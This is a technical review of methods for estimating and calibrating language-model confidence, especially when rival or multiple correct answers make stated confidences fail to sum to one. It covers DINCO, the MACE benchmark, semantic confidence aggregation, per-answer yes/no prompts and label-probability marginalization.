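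Dividing is meant to correct for a hypothesized suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, merely including a claim in the prompt may raise the model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give an extreme example from GPT-4.1, which was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia (the correct answer is three). Asked separately about each whole number from one to ten, the model stated 100% confidence for eight of them and 80% for the other two.

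Researchers tested the suggestibility hypothesis by adding up Qwen3-8B's confidence in ten answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The totals should be lower on questions the model got wrong if it recognised its own ignorance, and higher if it was suggestible. Both the mean and the median were higher for wrongly answered questions than for correctly answered ones, although some of the wrongly answered questions had totals near zero and others had very large ones. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a set of harder factual questions. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because nobody measured the model's confidence in a claim before the claim appeared in a prompt.

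### How the division works

Suppose a model's stated confidence in a claim is its underlying confidence multiplied by some factor due to suggestibility. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that this factor is about the same for all the rival answers to a question. If exactly one of those answers must be right and the underlying confidences sum to one, the stated confidences sum to the factor. Dividing each stated confidence by their total then recovers the underlying confidence.

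Real lists contain duplicates and gaps, so the full formula is more careful. Let c be the confidence in the main answer and c₁, c₂ and so on the confidences in the distractors:

adjusted confidence = c / max(1, c + u₁d₁c₁ + u₂d₂c₂ + …).

The weight u measures uniqueness. A small separate model estimates whether one answer implies another, and if two distractors mean the same thing, each counts half. The weight d measures contradiction, and is near 1 if the distractor conflicts with the main answer and near 0 if both could be true. For a claim about a role in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*, one distractor changed only the spelling, to "Chandani". Its contradiction weight was 0.00, so it added nothing to the divisor.

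The "max" keeps the divisor from falling below one. If the main answer has a confidence of 0.30 and two rivals have 0.10 and 0.05, the total is 0.45. Dividing by 0.45 would raise the main answer's confidence to 0.67, as if the list were certain to contain the correct answer. Dividing by one instead leaves it at 0.30.

The floor doesn't help when the total is above one. Dividing confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 by their total gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to one even if the correct answer is missing from the list.

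In a real example, Qwen3-8B had to say what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. Its main answer was "A gun". Here, confidence is the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct:

| Answer | Confidence | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Added to the divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun (main answer) | 1.00 | | | 1.00 |
| A bomb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
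| A stash of drugs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A set of keys | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A jar of spiders | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| A jar of pickled gherkins | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| A jar of pickles | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| A jar of honey | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| A secret weapon | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A pair of binoculars | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

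The published divisor is 5.91 (the rounded rows add up to 5.92), so the adjusted confidence in "A gun" is 1.00/5.91, or 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so a lenient marker would accept "A gun", and 0.17 would look much too low. But the model was just as sure about a bomb, drugs and gherkins, so its original 1.00 was almost no evidence of whether it knew the answer.

### What dividing achieves

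DINCO has one more step. It averages the divided confidence with the sample share, the proportion of repeated replies that give the same answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin report results with and without this step. With confidences that the models stated as numbers, the ECEs on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, were:

| Model | Stated confidence | Divided by the total | Full DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
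| Qwen3-8B | 0.310 | 0.232 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.364 | 0.069 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.226 | 0.183 | 0.037 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.311 | 0.267 | 0.101 |

Dividing alone lowered the ECE by 0.115 on average, and full DINCO lowered it by 0.196. For three of the models, much of the improvement came from the repeated samples. For Qwen3-1.7B, adding the samples made calibration worse, probably because its sample share was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.233.

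DINCO also did better than sampling alone, which takes the share of samples that give an answer as the confidence in that answer. With Qwen3-8B, DINCO was better calibrated with five samples and five distractors than sampling alone was with 100 samples.

With the probability of "Yes" as the confidence, GPT-4.1's ECE on SimpleQA fell from 0.547 to 0.164 after dividing and to 0.089 with full DINCO. Some providers don't give access to token probabilities, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that needs only the model's text. Its ECE was 0.161, better than the sample share's 0.220, but its AUROC was only 0.605, against 0.750 for the sample share. A user who has only the text and wants to find the wrong answers would do better with the sample share.

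Dividing can also overcorrect. With the larger Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, it raised the ECE from 0.153 to 0.194. The researchers don't report how much of this error is overconfidence and how much is underconfidence. But the divisor is never below one, so dividing can't raise a confidence, and average confidence can't have exceeded accuracy by more than the original 0.153 afterwards. If every bin had still been overconfident, the ECE would have equalled that excess. At least 0.02 of the new ECE must therefore be underconfidence.

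No direct test shows whether DINCO or the distribution prompt works better. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for ten guesses in one reply, with an ECE of 0.338 for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, but their prompt didn't require the confidences to sum to one or include a residual option. They also cite Nafar and colleagues, who found that asking separate questions and dividing the answers by their total worked better than asking one joint question, but their task was estimating the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another.

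Whether to ask for a distribution or ask about each answer separately may depend on how many replies the evaluator can collect and what they want to learn. Separate questions need many replies instead of one, but confidences that add up to six or nine are a clear warning that the model doesn't know the answer.

### Dividing by answers that don't exclude one another

Dividing makes sense only for rivals. With the three headache drugs, it would cut a correct confidence of 0.95 to 0.34.

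DINCO's contradiction weight should prevent this. "Ibuprofen is suitable" doesn't contradict "acetaminophen is suitable", so both rivals should have weights near 0, which leaves the divisor at one and the confidence at 0.95. But the small model that sets the weights may treat any two different answers as contradictory. In the cello-case example, it gave "A gun" and "A set of keys" a contradiction weight of 1.00, although one case can hold both. If it did the same with the drugs, the confidence would be 0.34 again.

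Overlapping answers worsen calibration even on trivia questions. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin removed both weights, the ECE from dividing alone rose from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3-8B. Removing the weights increases the divisor, which lowers the confidences further. By the same reasoning as for Qwen3-32B, at least 0.09 of the 0.358 must be underconfidence.

### Separate judgements by people

The probabilities people assign can also sum to more than one. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue that this happens because people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more probable. When there are only two possibilities, people's judgements sum to about one, but when there are more, the separate judgements generally sum to more than one. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues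 describe physicians, too, as discounting possibilities that a description doesn't mention.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models' separate judgements of four options also totalled well over 100%. This looks similar, but several mechanisms could produce such totals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin mention one that Zhu and Griffiths proposed for language models, in which the same prior, or starting assumption, influences every judgement. Suppose a model moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.5. If the chances of ten answers sum to one, the model's stated confidences would total 0.9 × 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.4. For a claim and its negation, they would total 0.9 × 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1, which matches the human pattern.

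If models are suggestible, so that any claim becomes more believable to them by appearing in a prompt, then their confidences in a claim and its negation should both rise, and the total should instead exceed one. An evaluator could check this by asking a model about each in separate prompts, using questions it knows little about. The result would affect the choice of remedy, because dividing the confidences by their total corrects a common multiplying factor but not a shift towards 0.5.

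### Too little left for "all other problems"

People also leave too little for possibilities that a list doesn't name, even when they have to make their numbers sum to 100. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students why cars fail to start. The students saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the causes of a failure into branches, and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree. Others saw a version with three branches missing, and the instructions told them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the average shares in *Facts vs. Fears*:

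| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Three branches removed (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Starting system | 0.195 | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 0.144 | Not shown |
| Mischief | 0.051 | Not shown |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 |

The missing branches had a combined share of 0.390 on the full tree. If people had moved all of it to "all other problems", that category would have received 0.468. It received 0.140, so only about a sixth of the missing share went there, and the rest went to the causes still listed. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and gave "all other problems" 0.227 when it should have received 0.611.

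Expertise helped only a little. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience gave the category 0.215 on the first shortened tree, but the estimates of mechanics who saw the full tree implied that it should have received 0.441.

These figures measure consistency rather than calibration, because the "correct" 0.468 comes from other people's estimates, not from repair records. The study can't show how often batteries fail, but it does show that removing a cause from a list makes the remaining causes seem more likely.

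The cause of the error is less clear. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) test three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). A language model could make the same error for any of these reasons, or because it learned from text written by people who make it. Similar numbers from people and models would therefore not show that the error has the same cause in both.

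The study's results suggest a weakness in the residual option. Adding "None of the above" makes one the correct total, but the model may still give that option too little confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu don't report how much it got. With the distribution prompt, Qwen3-4B's main answer on HotpotQA was wrong 66% of the time, so the other candidates and "None of the above" should together have had about 0.66. If all of the ECE of 0.322 was overconfidence, they had only about 0.34. We can't tell from these averages how much of the shortfall was in "None of the above".

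An evaluator can repeat the fault-tree experiment on a model. The evaluator first asks the model for a distribution over all the options of a multiple-choice question plus "None of the above", then asks the same question in a fresh conversation with some options deleted. If the deleted options received 0.40 in total, "None of the above" should gain about 0.40. The test is most useful when the evaluator deletes the correct option, because "None of the above" is then the right answer and the confidence in it can be scored directly.

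## Asking for confidences when several answers may be right

Measuring confidence as a share of samples is misleading on multi-label questions because the correct answers split the samples among them. In the headache example from Wang and colleagues, ibuprofen is the more common of the two correct answers, but its share is only 0.6. On a single-label question, a correct answer with that share would mean that 8 of the 20 samples were wrong, whereas here only 2 are.

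### A benchmark with a known number of correct answers

To measure this effect, the researchers built MACE (Multi-Answer Confidence Estimation), a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. It covers six domains: awards, political offices, administrative regions, rivers, languages and types of number. Each domain has 500 questions for each number of correct answers.

Every question asks for one example, such as a person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range of years adds correct answers without otherwise changing the question. For rivers and languages, the researchers combined up to three subjects in one question, such as by asking for a country that any of three rivers flows through. They also had people check the answer keys for gaps, because a model that confidently named a prizewinner missing from the key would look overconfident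 even though it was right.

They tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on nine models, all from 2024: four sizes of Qwen2.5 (7 to 72 billion parameters), two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The methods that compare samples used 20 replies per question.

### Which confidences fall

These are the averages for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers | Confidence minus accuracy, six answers |
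|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% | |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3% | 35.9% | −25.8 points |
| Highest stated confidence in a list | 81.9% | 56.9% | −4.8 points |
| Single stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% | +30.6 points |

Agreement between samples is close to accuracy when one answer is correct and far below it when six are. The comparison is slightly inexact because accuracy comes from a separate reply at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable next token, but the 26-point gap is too large for that to explain. A single stated confidence hardly changes between the two cases and stays far too high.

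Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled replies vary in meaning, has the same weakness as agreement. The researchers convert an entropy H into a confidence of e⁻ᴴ. If a model divides its replies equally among N correct answers, H is log N and the confidence is 1/N, so six equally common correct answers give 0.17. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average confidence fell from 60.8% to 45.2%.

The list result is the most directly relevant to the tendency to sum to one. The prompt requests several answers and a confidence in each, without specifying a total. With more correct answers available, the highest confidence in the list fell by 25 points, while the confidence in an answer given alone fell by 2.5. The leading answer should be at least as likely to be right when more answers are correct, so its confidence should not have dropped. Dividing a roughly fixed total among a larger number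 of plausible answers would produce this pattern.

The same measure fell in eight of the nine models, for example from 89.6% to 67.4% for GPT-4o and from 83.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini. It stayed at about 96% for Llama-3.1-8B. None of these models had the calibration training that Puri and colleagues used, so the results suggest that models commonly divide up their confidence when they list answers. But the nine-model study reports only the highest confidence in each list, not the totals.

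### Correct answers don't get equal shares

If correct answers always split the total equally, an evaluator who knew how many there were could correct each confidence by multiplying it by that number. For example, five correct answers with 0.20 each would all be corrected to 1.00. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested whether the shares are equal in three decision models, which give the listed options probabilities that always sum to one.

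Munot gave Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions lists of five copies of a correct option, which differed only in a random label and position. Each copy should have received 0.20. The gap between the highest and lowest copy averaged 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 points for the other two models. Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers. In one list, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the first copy 0.82. Multiplying that by five would give 4.1, but a confidence can't exceed 1.

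Unequal shares also appear when the options differ. In one question, the model has to select every passage that supports the answer to whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The answer depends on both players' dates of birth, which are in separate passages. All three models gave more than 0.90 to Rubin's passage and less than 0.10 to Sharapova's. A user who accepted only options above 0.25 would miss half of the evidence.

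These probabilities come straight from the decision models' output, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model writing its own confidences would divide its confidence as unevenly. But it rules out a general correction based on the number of correct answers.

### Why larger models lose more

Agreement between samples was lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one, and the drop was greater in larger models. It was 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.4 for Llama-3.1-70B, 1.2 for the smallest Qwen2.5 and 5.6 for the largest, and 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 17.5 for GPT-4o.

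Wang and colleagues think that larger models know more of the correct answers. A model that knows both winners of the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics may alternate between Martin Perl and Frederick Reines when asked to name one. A model that knows only of Perl will keep repeating his name, so it will look more confident than the model that knows both.

To measure knowledge, they grouped each model's 20 samples by meaning, added up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and counted the groups with a sum of at least 0.1. Larger models had more such groups, and the difference grew with the number of correct answers. However, this measure can overstate knowledge, because it counts a wrong answer if the model gives it enough probability.

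The link between this count and agreement is also uneven. For GPT-4o, more groups went with less agreement, with a rank correlation of −0.82 on questions with one correct answer and −0.68 on those with six. For Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models with the steepest drops, the correlation weakened from −0.39 to −0.06. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was positive throughout. One possible reason is the threshold, since both the count and the agreement are low when a model scatters its guesses so widely that no group reaches 0.1. Counting the different *correct* answers among the samples would test the explanation more directly.

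A separate experiment gives the explanation some support. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 539 questions with one correct answer to matched versions that accept any of several. For Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1, all 16 confidence measures became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones when several answers were acceptable. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, several measures improved slightly, perhaps because these models have often learned only one of the answers. But all 16 became worse for Gemma-3-12B, which is about the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

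### Asking afterwards whether an answer is right

An evaluator can also get the answer first and then ask about it in a new prompt. Wang and colleagues either asked whether the answer was true or false and took the probability of the word "True", or asked for a confidence between 0 and 1. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average probability of "True" fell only from 79.2% to 75.4% as the number of correct answers rose from one to six. The stated confidence fell from 63.6% to 54.4%.

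Confidence is steadier with the true-or-false question because the model no longer has to choose between answers. Whether Perl won the prize doesn't depend on whether Reines won it too, which is also the reason for asking one yes-or-no question per answer. When the prompt also showed other candidate answers, the average confidence was almost constant, at 88.1% and 87.8%. That is better than a falling confidence, but confidence would ideally have risen, since accuracy rose by almost 14 points.

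Confidences obtained this way were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-70B, first on questions with one correct answer and then on all four kinds of question mixed together:

| Measure | One correct answer | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Asked afterwards, probability of "True" | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Asked afterwards, stated number | 0.665 | 0.639 |
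| Single stated confidence | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Highest stated confidence in a list | 0.607 | 0.484 |

The average probability of "True" is steadier than average agreement, but its ranking of answers isn't. Mixing the questions lowered its ranking score by 0.062, slightly more than it lowered agreement's.

Models may judge answers poorly here because they are overconfident in their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares a model's confidence in the same answer when it is presented as the model's own and when it is presented as a user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's. Wang and colleagues' prompts describe the answer as the model's, so it would be easy to test presenting it as a user's instead.

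*Why Don't You Know?* casts more doubt on asking for a confidence after the answer. For GPT-4.1, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.921 on single-answer questions, by far the best of the 16 measures, but only 0.625 on the versions with several answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC fell from 0.819 to 0.519, which is close to guessing. Averaged over five models, it fell more for this measure than for any other.

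The answer keys might explain part of the collapse. They come from an existing dataset. The annotators' instructions for the several-answer versions cover the wording of each question and whether the listed answers fit it, but not whether the list is complete. If GPT-4.1 gave a correct answer that was missing from the key, the answer would be marked wrong and its justified confidence would count against the model. GPT-4.1 got only 44 of these questions wrong, so a few such cases would noticeably lower its AUROC. All 44 could be checked by hand in an afternoon.

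Results for newer models are mixed. The same experiment scored confidence measures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 by how much accuracy improves when a user discards the least confident answers. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. When several answers were acceptable, asking the model for a confidence number after it answered scored 0.475 for GPT-5.4, the best of the five measures tested, but 0.209 for GPT-5.6, where it ranked third. Counting the different answers among GPT-5.6's samples scored −0.029, slightly worse than discarding at random.

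### Adding up the probabilities of the samples

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA). It bases confidence on all the answers that are likely under the model, so correct answers add to the confidence instead of competing. The full version groups the sampled replies by meaning and drops groups with little probability. Skipping both steps made almost no difference, so the simplest version adds up the token probabilities of all 20 replies.

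For Llama-3.1-70B, this sum had an AUROC of 0.767 on the mixed questions, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On questions with one correct answer, the two were nearly equal, at 0.805 and 0.802. SCA was also the best measure on the mixed questions for four of the five other models tested. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probability of "True" did better, at 0.770 compared with 0.738 for SCA. On 500 single-answer questions from another dataset, NQ-open, agreement did better than SCA, at 0.780 compared with 0.756.

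The improvement is small, and the formula suggests why. SCA counts repeated replies every time they appear. If a reply has probability p, the model produces it in a fraction p of the samples, and each time it adds p to the sum. One sample therefore adds p² on average for each possible reply, and 20 samples add

expected sum = 20 × (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

The part in brackets is the chance that two samples are identical. SCA is therefore another measure of agreement, and it still falls when a model divides its replies among several correct answers. The examples below are made up, and assume that each answer has only one wording:

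| Possible replies | Chance of a correct reply | Largest share | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct (0.90), one wrong (0.10) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16.4 |
| Two correct (0.60 and 0.30), one wrong (0.10) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 9.2 |
| Six correct (0.15 each), one wrong (0.10) | 0.90 | 0.15 | 2.9 |
| One wrong (0.50), many other wrong ones | 0 | 0.50 | About 5 |
| One wrong (1.00) | 0 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

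The first three models are equally likely to be right, but their sums range from 16.4 to 2.9. The model with six correct answers scores below one that is always wrong. The sum divided by 20 always lies between the largest share and its square, so it stays fairly close to agreement.

Counting each different reply once would remove the penalty for having several correct answers. But if every possible reply turned up among the samples, the sum would be 1.00 in all five rows, including the two where the model is always wrong. The researchers saw an extreme case of this when they added up the groups' shares of the samples instead of their token probabilities. Without a threshold, the shares summed to one on every question, so the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

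As the table shows, the sum can be far greater than one. In practice, about a tenth of the groups of replies from Llama-3.1-70B had a sum of 1.0 or more, according to an appendix. The sum grows with the number of samples, so 40 samples would roughly double it. Dividing by the number of samples would keep it between 0 and 1, but wouldn't turn it into the chance that an answer is correct.

SCA produces one number per question, so it doesn't give any single answer a probability either. If the samples contain acetaminophen, ibuprofen and an unsuitable drug, the user gets the same confidence whichever of the three the model recommends.

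### Fluent wrong answers

SCA gives its highest score to a model that always repeats the same reply, right or wrong. Wang and colleagues rely on the assumption that models give more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones, which is true often enough to produce an AUROC of 0.767. The assumption fails when a model makes the same error consistently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on questions where all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.46, compared with 0.88 for errors where the samples disagreed.

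Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors, because models learn them from people. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Neither test included SCA, but SCA uses the same kind of evidence.

The length of a reply also matters, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of three tokens has a probability of 0.73 and one of ten tokens has 0.35. A short wrong name can therefore add more to the sum than a long correct one. The questions in MACE have short factual answers, which limits this effect, but it would probably be larger on questions that need a sentence or a program.

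No calculation based only on the samples can fully solve the problem. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, contrast two questions. When asked which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, a model could reasonably answer metformin, a sulfonylurea or a DPP-4 inhibitor, so a model that divides its replies among them may know the subject well. When asked which hormone is lacking in type 1 diabetes, a model should answer only insulin, so one that divides its replies among three hormones in the same proportions doesn't know the answer.

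Their proof compares two cases in which the model gives the same replies but the true distribution of answers differs. Suppose the model distributes its probability over K answers. In the first case, the true distribution is identical to the model's, so the model's error is zero. In the second, the only correct answer is the one to which the model gives the least probability, q, and they define the error as −log q. Since q can't be more than 1/K, this error is at least log K. Any score calculated from the model's distribution alone is the same in both cases.

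Such scores may still be useful on average. The definition of error is also strict. A model that always recommends metformin gives an acceptable answer but has a large error because it never mentions the other drugs. The proof also doesn't cover methods that use other information. A true-or-false question adds another judgement by the model, and an evaluator who knows whether a question allows several answers can take that into account when the samples disagree.

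### Good ranking is not calibration

Wang and colleagues describe SCA's results as better calibration, but AUROC measures only ranking, and they don't report an ECE or a Brier score for SCA. To turn a sum of 9.2 into a probability, an evaluator would have to use a set of marked questions to find out how often the model was right when its sum was near 9.2. The evaluator would have to repeat this for a different model or number of samples.

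A measure can also have roughly the right average and still rank answers badly. On questions with four correct answers, the highest stated confidence in Llama-3.1-70B's lists averaged 62.1%, close to its accuracy of 59.9%. But on a mixture of questions with one, two and four correct answers, the AUROC of this measure was 0.512, so it barely helped identify wrong answers.

### Asking for every correct answer

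The samples compete partly because each prompt asks for only one answer. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) asked for every correct answer instead. One of their 2,042 questions asks who the judges were in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Two replies that name the same three judges agree completely, so knowing more correct answers no longer makes a model look unsure.

With models from 2023 and 2024, agreement between five such replies still predicted how many of the listed answers were correct. Token probabilities became less useful when several answers were correct. For Llama3-8B on factual questions, the AUROC based on the probability of each answer's first token fell from 0.817 with one correct answer to 0.696 with several. This study, too, measured ranking and explicitly excluded calibration.

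Asking for the whole set works best when the set is small and well defined, like a panel of judges. If the question is about headache drugs instead, two good replies might list different suitable products and appear to disagree. The agreement score also covers the reply as a whole, so if a model consistently names two judges correctly and one incorrectly, the score can't show which name to doubt.

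## Giving each answer its own probability

To find out which name on a list to doubt, a user needs a probability for each name that doesn't depend on the others. The main ways of getting one differ in what they require and how much work they add:

| Method | What it requires | Work per question |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question per answer | A prompt | One short reply per answer |
| Adding up the probabilities of possible replies | Token probabilities | A search through many replies |
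| A sigmoid output for each label | A fixed set of labels and fully labelled examples | One pass through a classifier |
| A confidence classifier or recalibration | Marked answers | One pass, or one lookup, per answer |
| Retraining the model | Marked questions and a long training run | Nothing extra |

### One yes-or-no question per answer

The evaluator first collects the candidate answers, then uses a new prompt for each one to show the model the question and that single answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The confidence is either the probability of the word "yes" or a number that the model states. Within each prompt, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" still sum to one, as they should, because an answer is either correct or not. But a high probability of "yes" for ibuprofen does not lower the probability of "yes" for aspirin, so the three headache drugs can get 0.95, 0.95 and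 0.90.

Ma and colleagues tested this method with Llama 3 70B on two multi-label datasets: GoEmotions, whose 27 emotions they merged into seven, and a set of texts labelled with six moral values. For each text and label, they asked the model whether the label was "reasonable" and recorded the probability it assigned to that word. The target was the share of annotators who had chosen the label, so if two of four chose joy, its target was 0.50.

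They compared several methods by L1 distance and F1. L1 distance adds up the absolute errors over all the labels, so lower is better. F1 measures how well the selected labels match the annotators', and 1 is perfect. The first-step baseline takes the model's scores just before it writes its first label, subtracts the score for "none" from each label's score, and applies a sigmoid to each difference.

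| Method | GoEmotions, L1 | GoEmotions, F1 | Moral values, L1 | Moral values, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-step baseline | 4.71 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| Labels the model wrote, treated as certain | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| One question per label | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| One question per pair of labels | 2.64 | 0.41 | 2.11 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

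The drop from 4.71 to 1.32 is measured against a very weak baseline, since stating 0.5 for all seven emotions could never give an L1 distance above 3.5. On GoEmotions, treating the labels that the model wrote as certain did as well as asking separate questions, and on moral values it did better. But the separate questions avoided confident errors. On a logarithmic penalty, which grows steeply when a method is sure and wrong, they scored 3.60 on GoEmotions, compared with 24.11 for the written labels.

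Classifiers trained on labelled examples did much better. These were BERT, a far smaller and older language model, and a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the large model's internal activations. Both need only one pass per text, while asking separate questions takes one pass per label. Separate questions therefore make most sense when there is no labelled data.

Asking about pairs of labels takes more computation and works worse. With seven emotions and "none", there are 28 pairs to compare. Each comparison also makes the answers compete again, since a model comparing joy and surprise has to reject one even if both fit.

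The question needs careful wording. Asking whether an answer is "reasonable" may work for emotions, but many diagnoses can be reasonable for a patient who has only one disease. The model is most likely to err by saying yes too often, because a claim can seem more credible just by appearing in a prompt. On MACE, asking the model afterwards also ranked answers less well than measuring agreement between samples.

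### Adding up the probabilities of possible replies

If a model writes a list of labels, an evaluator with access to token probabilities can calculate how likely each label is to appear anywhere in the list. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, did this for LLaMA Guard, a model that checks text for harmful content. It writes "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories that the text violates, such as S1 and S3. Suppose it has only four possible replies to a text:

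| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Unsafe: S1, S3 | 0.50 |
| Unsafe: S1 | 0.30 |
| Unsafe: S3 | 0.10 |
| Safe | 0.10 |

The marginal probability of a category is the total probability of the replies that contain it. It is 0.80 for S1 and 0.60 for S3. These sum to 1.40, the average number of categories in a reply.

Two measures that take less computation use only the reply that the model wrote. If it wrote "Unsafe: S1, S3", the conditional probability of S3 is the chance of writing it after S1, which is 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63. The joint probability is the product of the chances of every token up to and including S3, which is 0.50. Neither measure includes the probability of the reply that contains S3 alone.

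Real models have far too many possible replies to add up. Praharaj and Kasundra therefore search only the likely ones. At each step, they follow the most probable tokens until these cover about 99% of the probability, and they abandon a path once its probability falls below one in ten million. The marginal probabilities had the highest AUROC for every model and dataset:

| Model | Synthetic texts, conditional | Synthetic texts, marginal | BeaverTails, conditional | BeaverTails, marginal |
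|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 2 | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.777 | 0.906 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.677 | 0.809 |

Other language models wrote the synthetic set's texts, about 2,300 in all, to violate at least two or three categories each, while BeaverTails is an existing benchmark. Praharaj and Kasundra don't report an ECE or a Brier score, so we don't know whether categories with a marginal probability of 0.80 are correct 80% of the time.

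A shortcut in the search can also make less obvious labels look too unlikely. When the model gives a probability above 0.7 to ending its reply, the search stops exploring alternatives at that point. If a model would stop after S1 75% of the time and add S3 the other 25%, the search could miss that 25%.

The model has to be told to list every label that applies. A marginal probability is the chance that the model *writes* a label, so if it is told to name one headache drug, the drugs' probabilities sum to one again. If it is told to name exactly three different drugs, the probabilities sum to three, however many drugs are suitable.

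An evaluator who can't see token probabilities can sample complete lists and count how many contain each answer. With 20 lists, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.11. Ma and colleagues tried a method that needs only one reply and its token probabilities. They recorded each label's probability at every step and kept the highest. The L1 distance was 1.27 on GoEmotions and 0.92 on moral values, slightly lower than when the model was asked about each label separately. But the model usually gives a label a probability close to one at the step where it writes that label, so the method makes most written labels look almost certain.

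### Training with softmax or sigmoid

If the possible labels are known in advance, an engineer can train a classifier with one output per label. The loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, determines what the outputs mean. For a tweet where joy and surprise are correct and anger is wrong, a softmax loss adds up −log of the share given to each correct label. Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for sigmoid outputs, adds −log of the probability for each correct label and −log of 1 minus the probability for each wrong one.

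| Joy | Surprise | Anger | Softmax loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Impossible | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Impossible | 0.03 |

The softmax classifier can't give both correct labels a probability above 0.50, even when both are clearly correct. Raising joy to 0.90 leaves at most 0.10 for surprise, which increases the loss. The sigmoid classifier can give both labels probabilities close to 1.

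The same happens when the labels are uncertain. If the real chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the softmax shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the expected softmax loss is

−(p₁ log s₁ + p₂ log s₂ + …).

Moving a tiny amount of share from label 2 to label 1 lowers the first term at a rate of p₁/s₁ and raises the second at a rate of p₂/s₂. At the minimum, these rates are equal, so the shares are proportional to the real chances. Since the shares sum to one, each is the label's real chance divided by the sum of all the real chances. Binary cross-entropy instead has a separate term for each label, and each term is lowest when the output equals that label's real chance.

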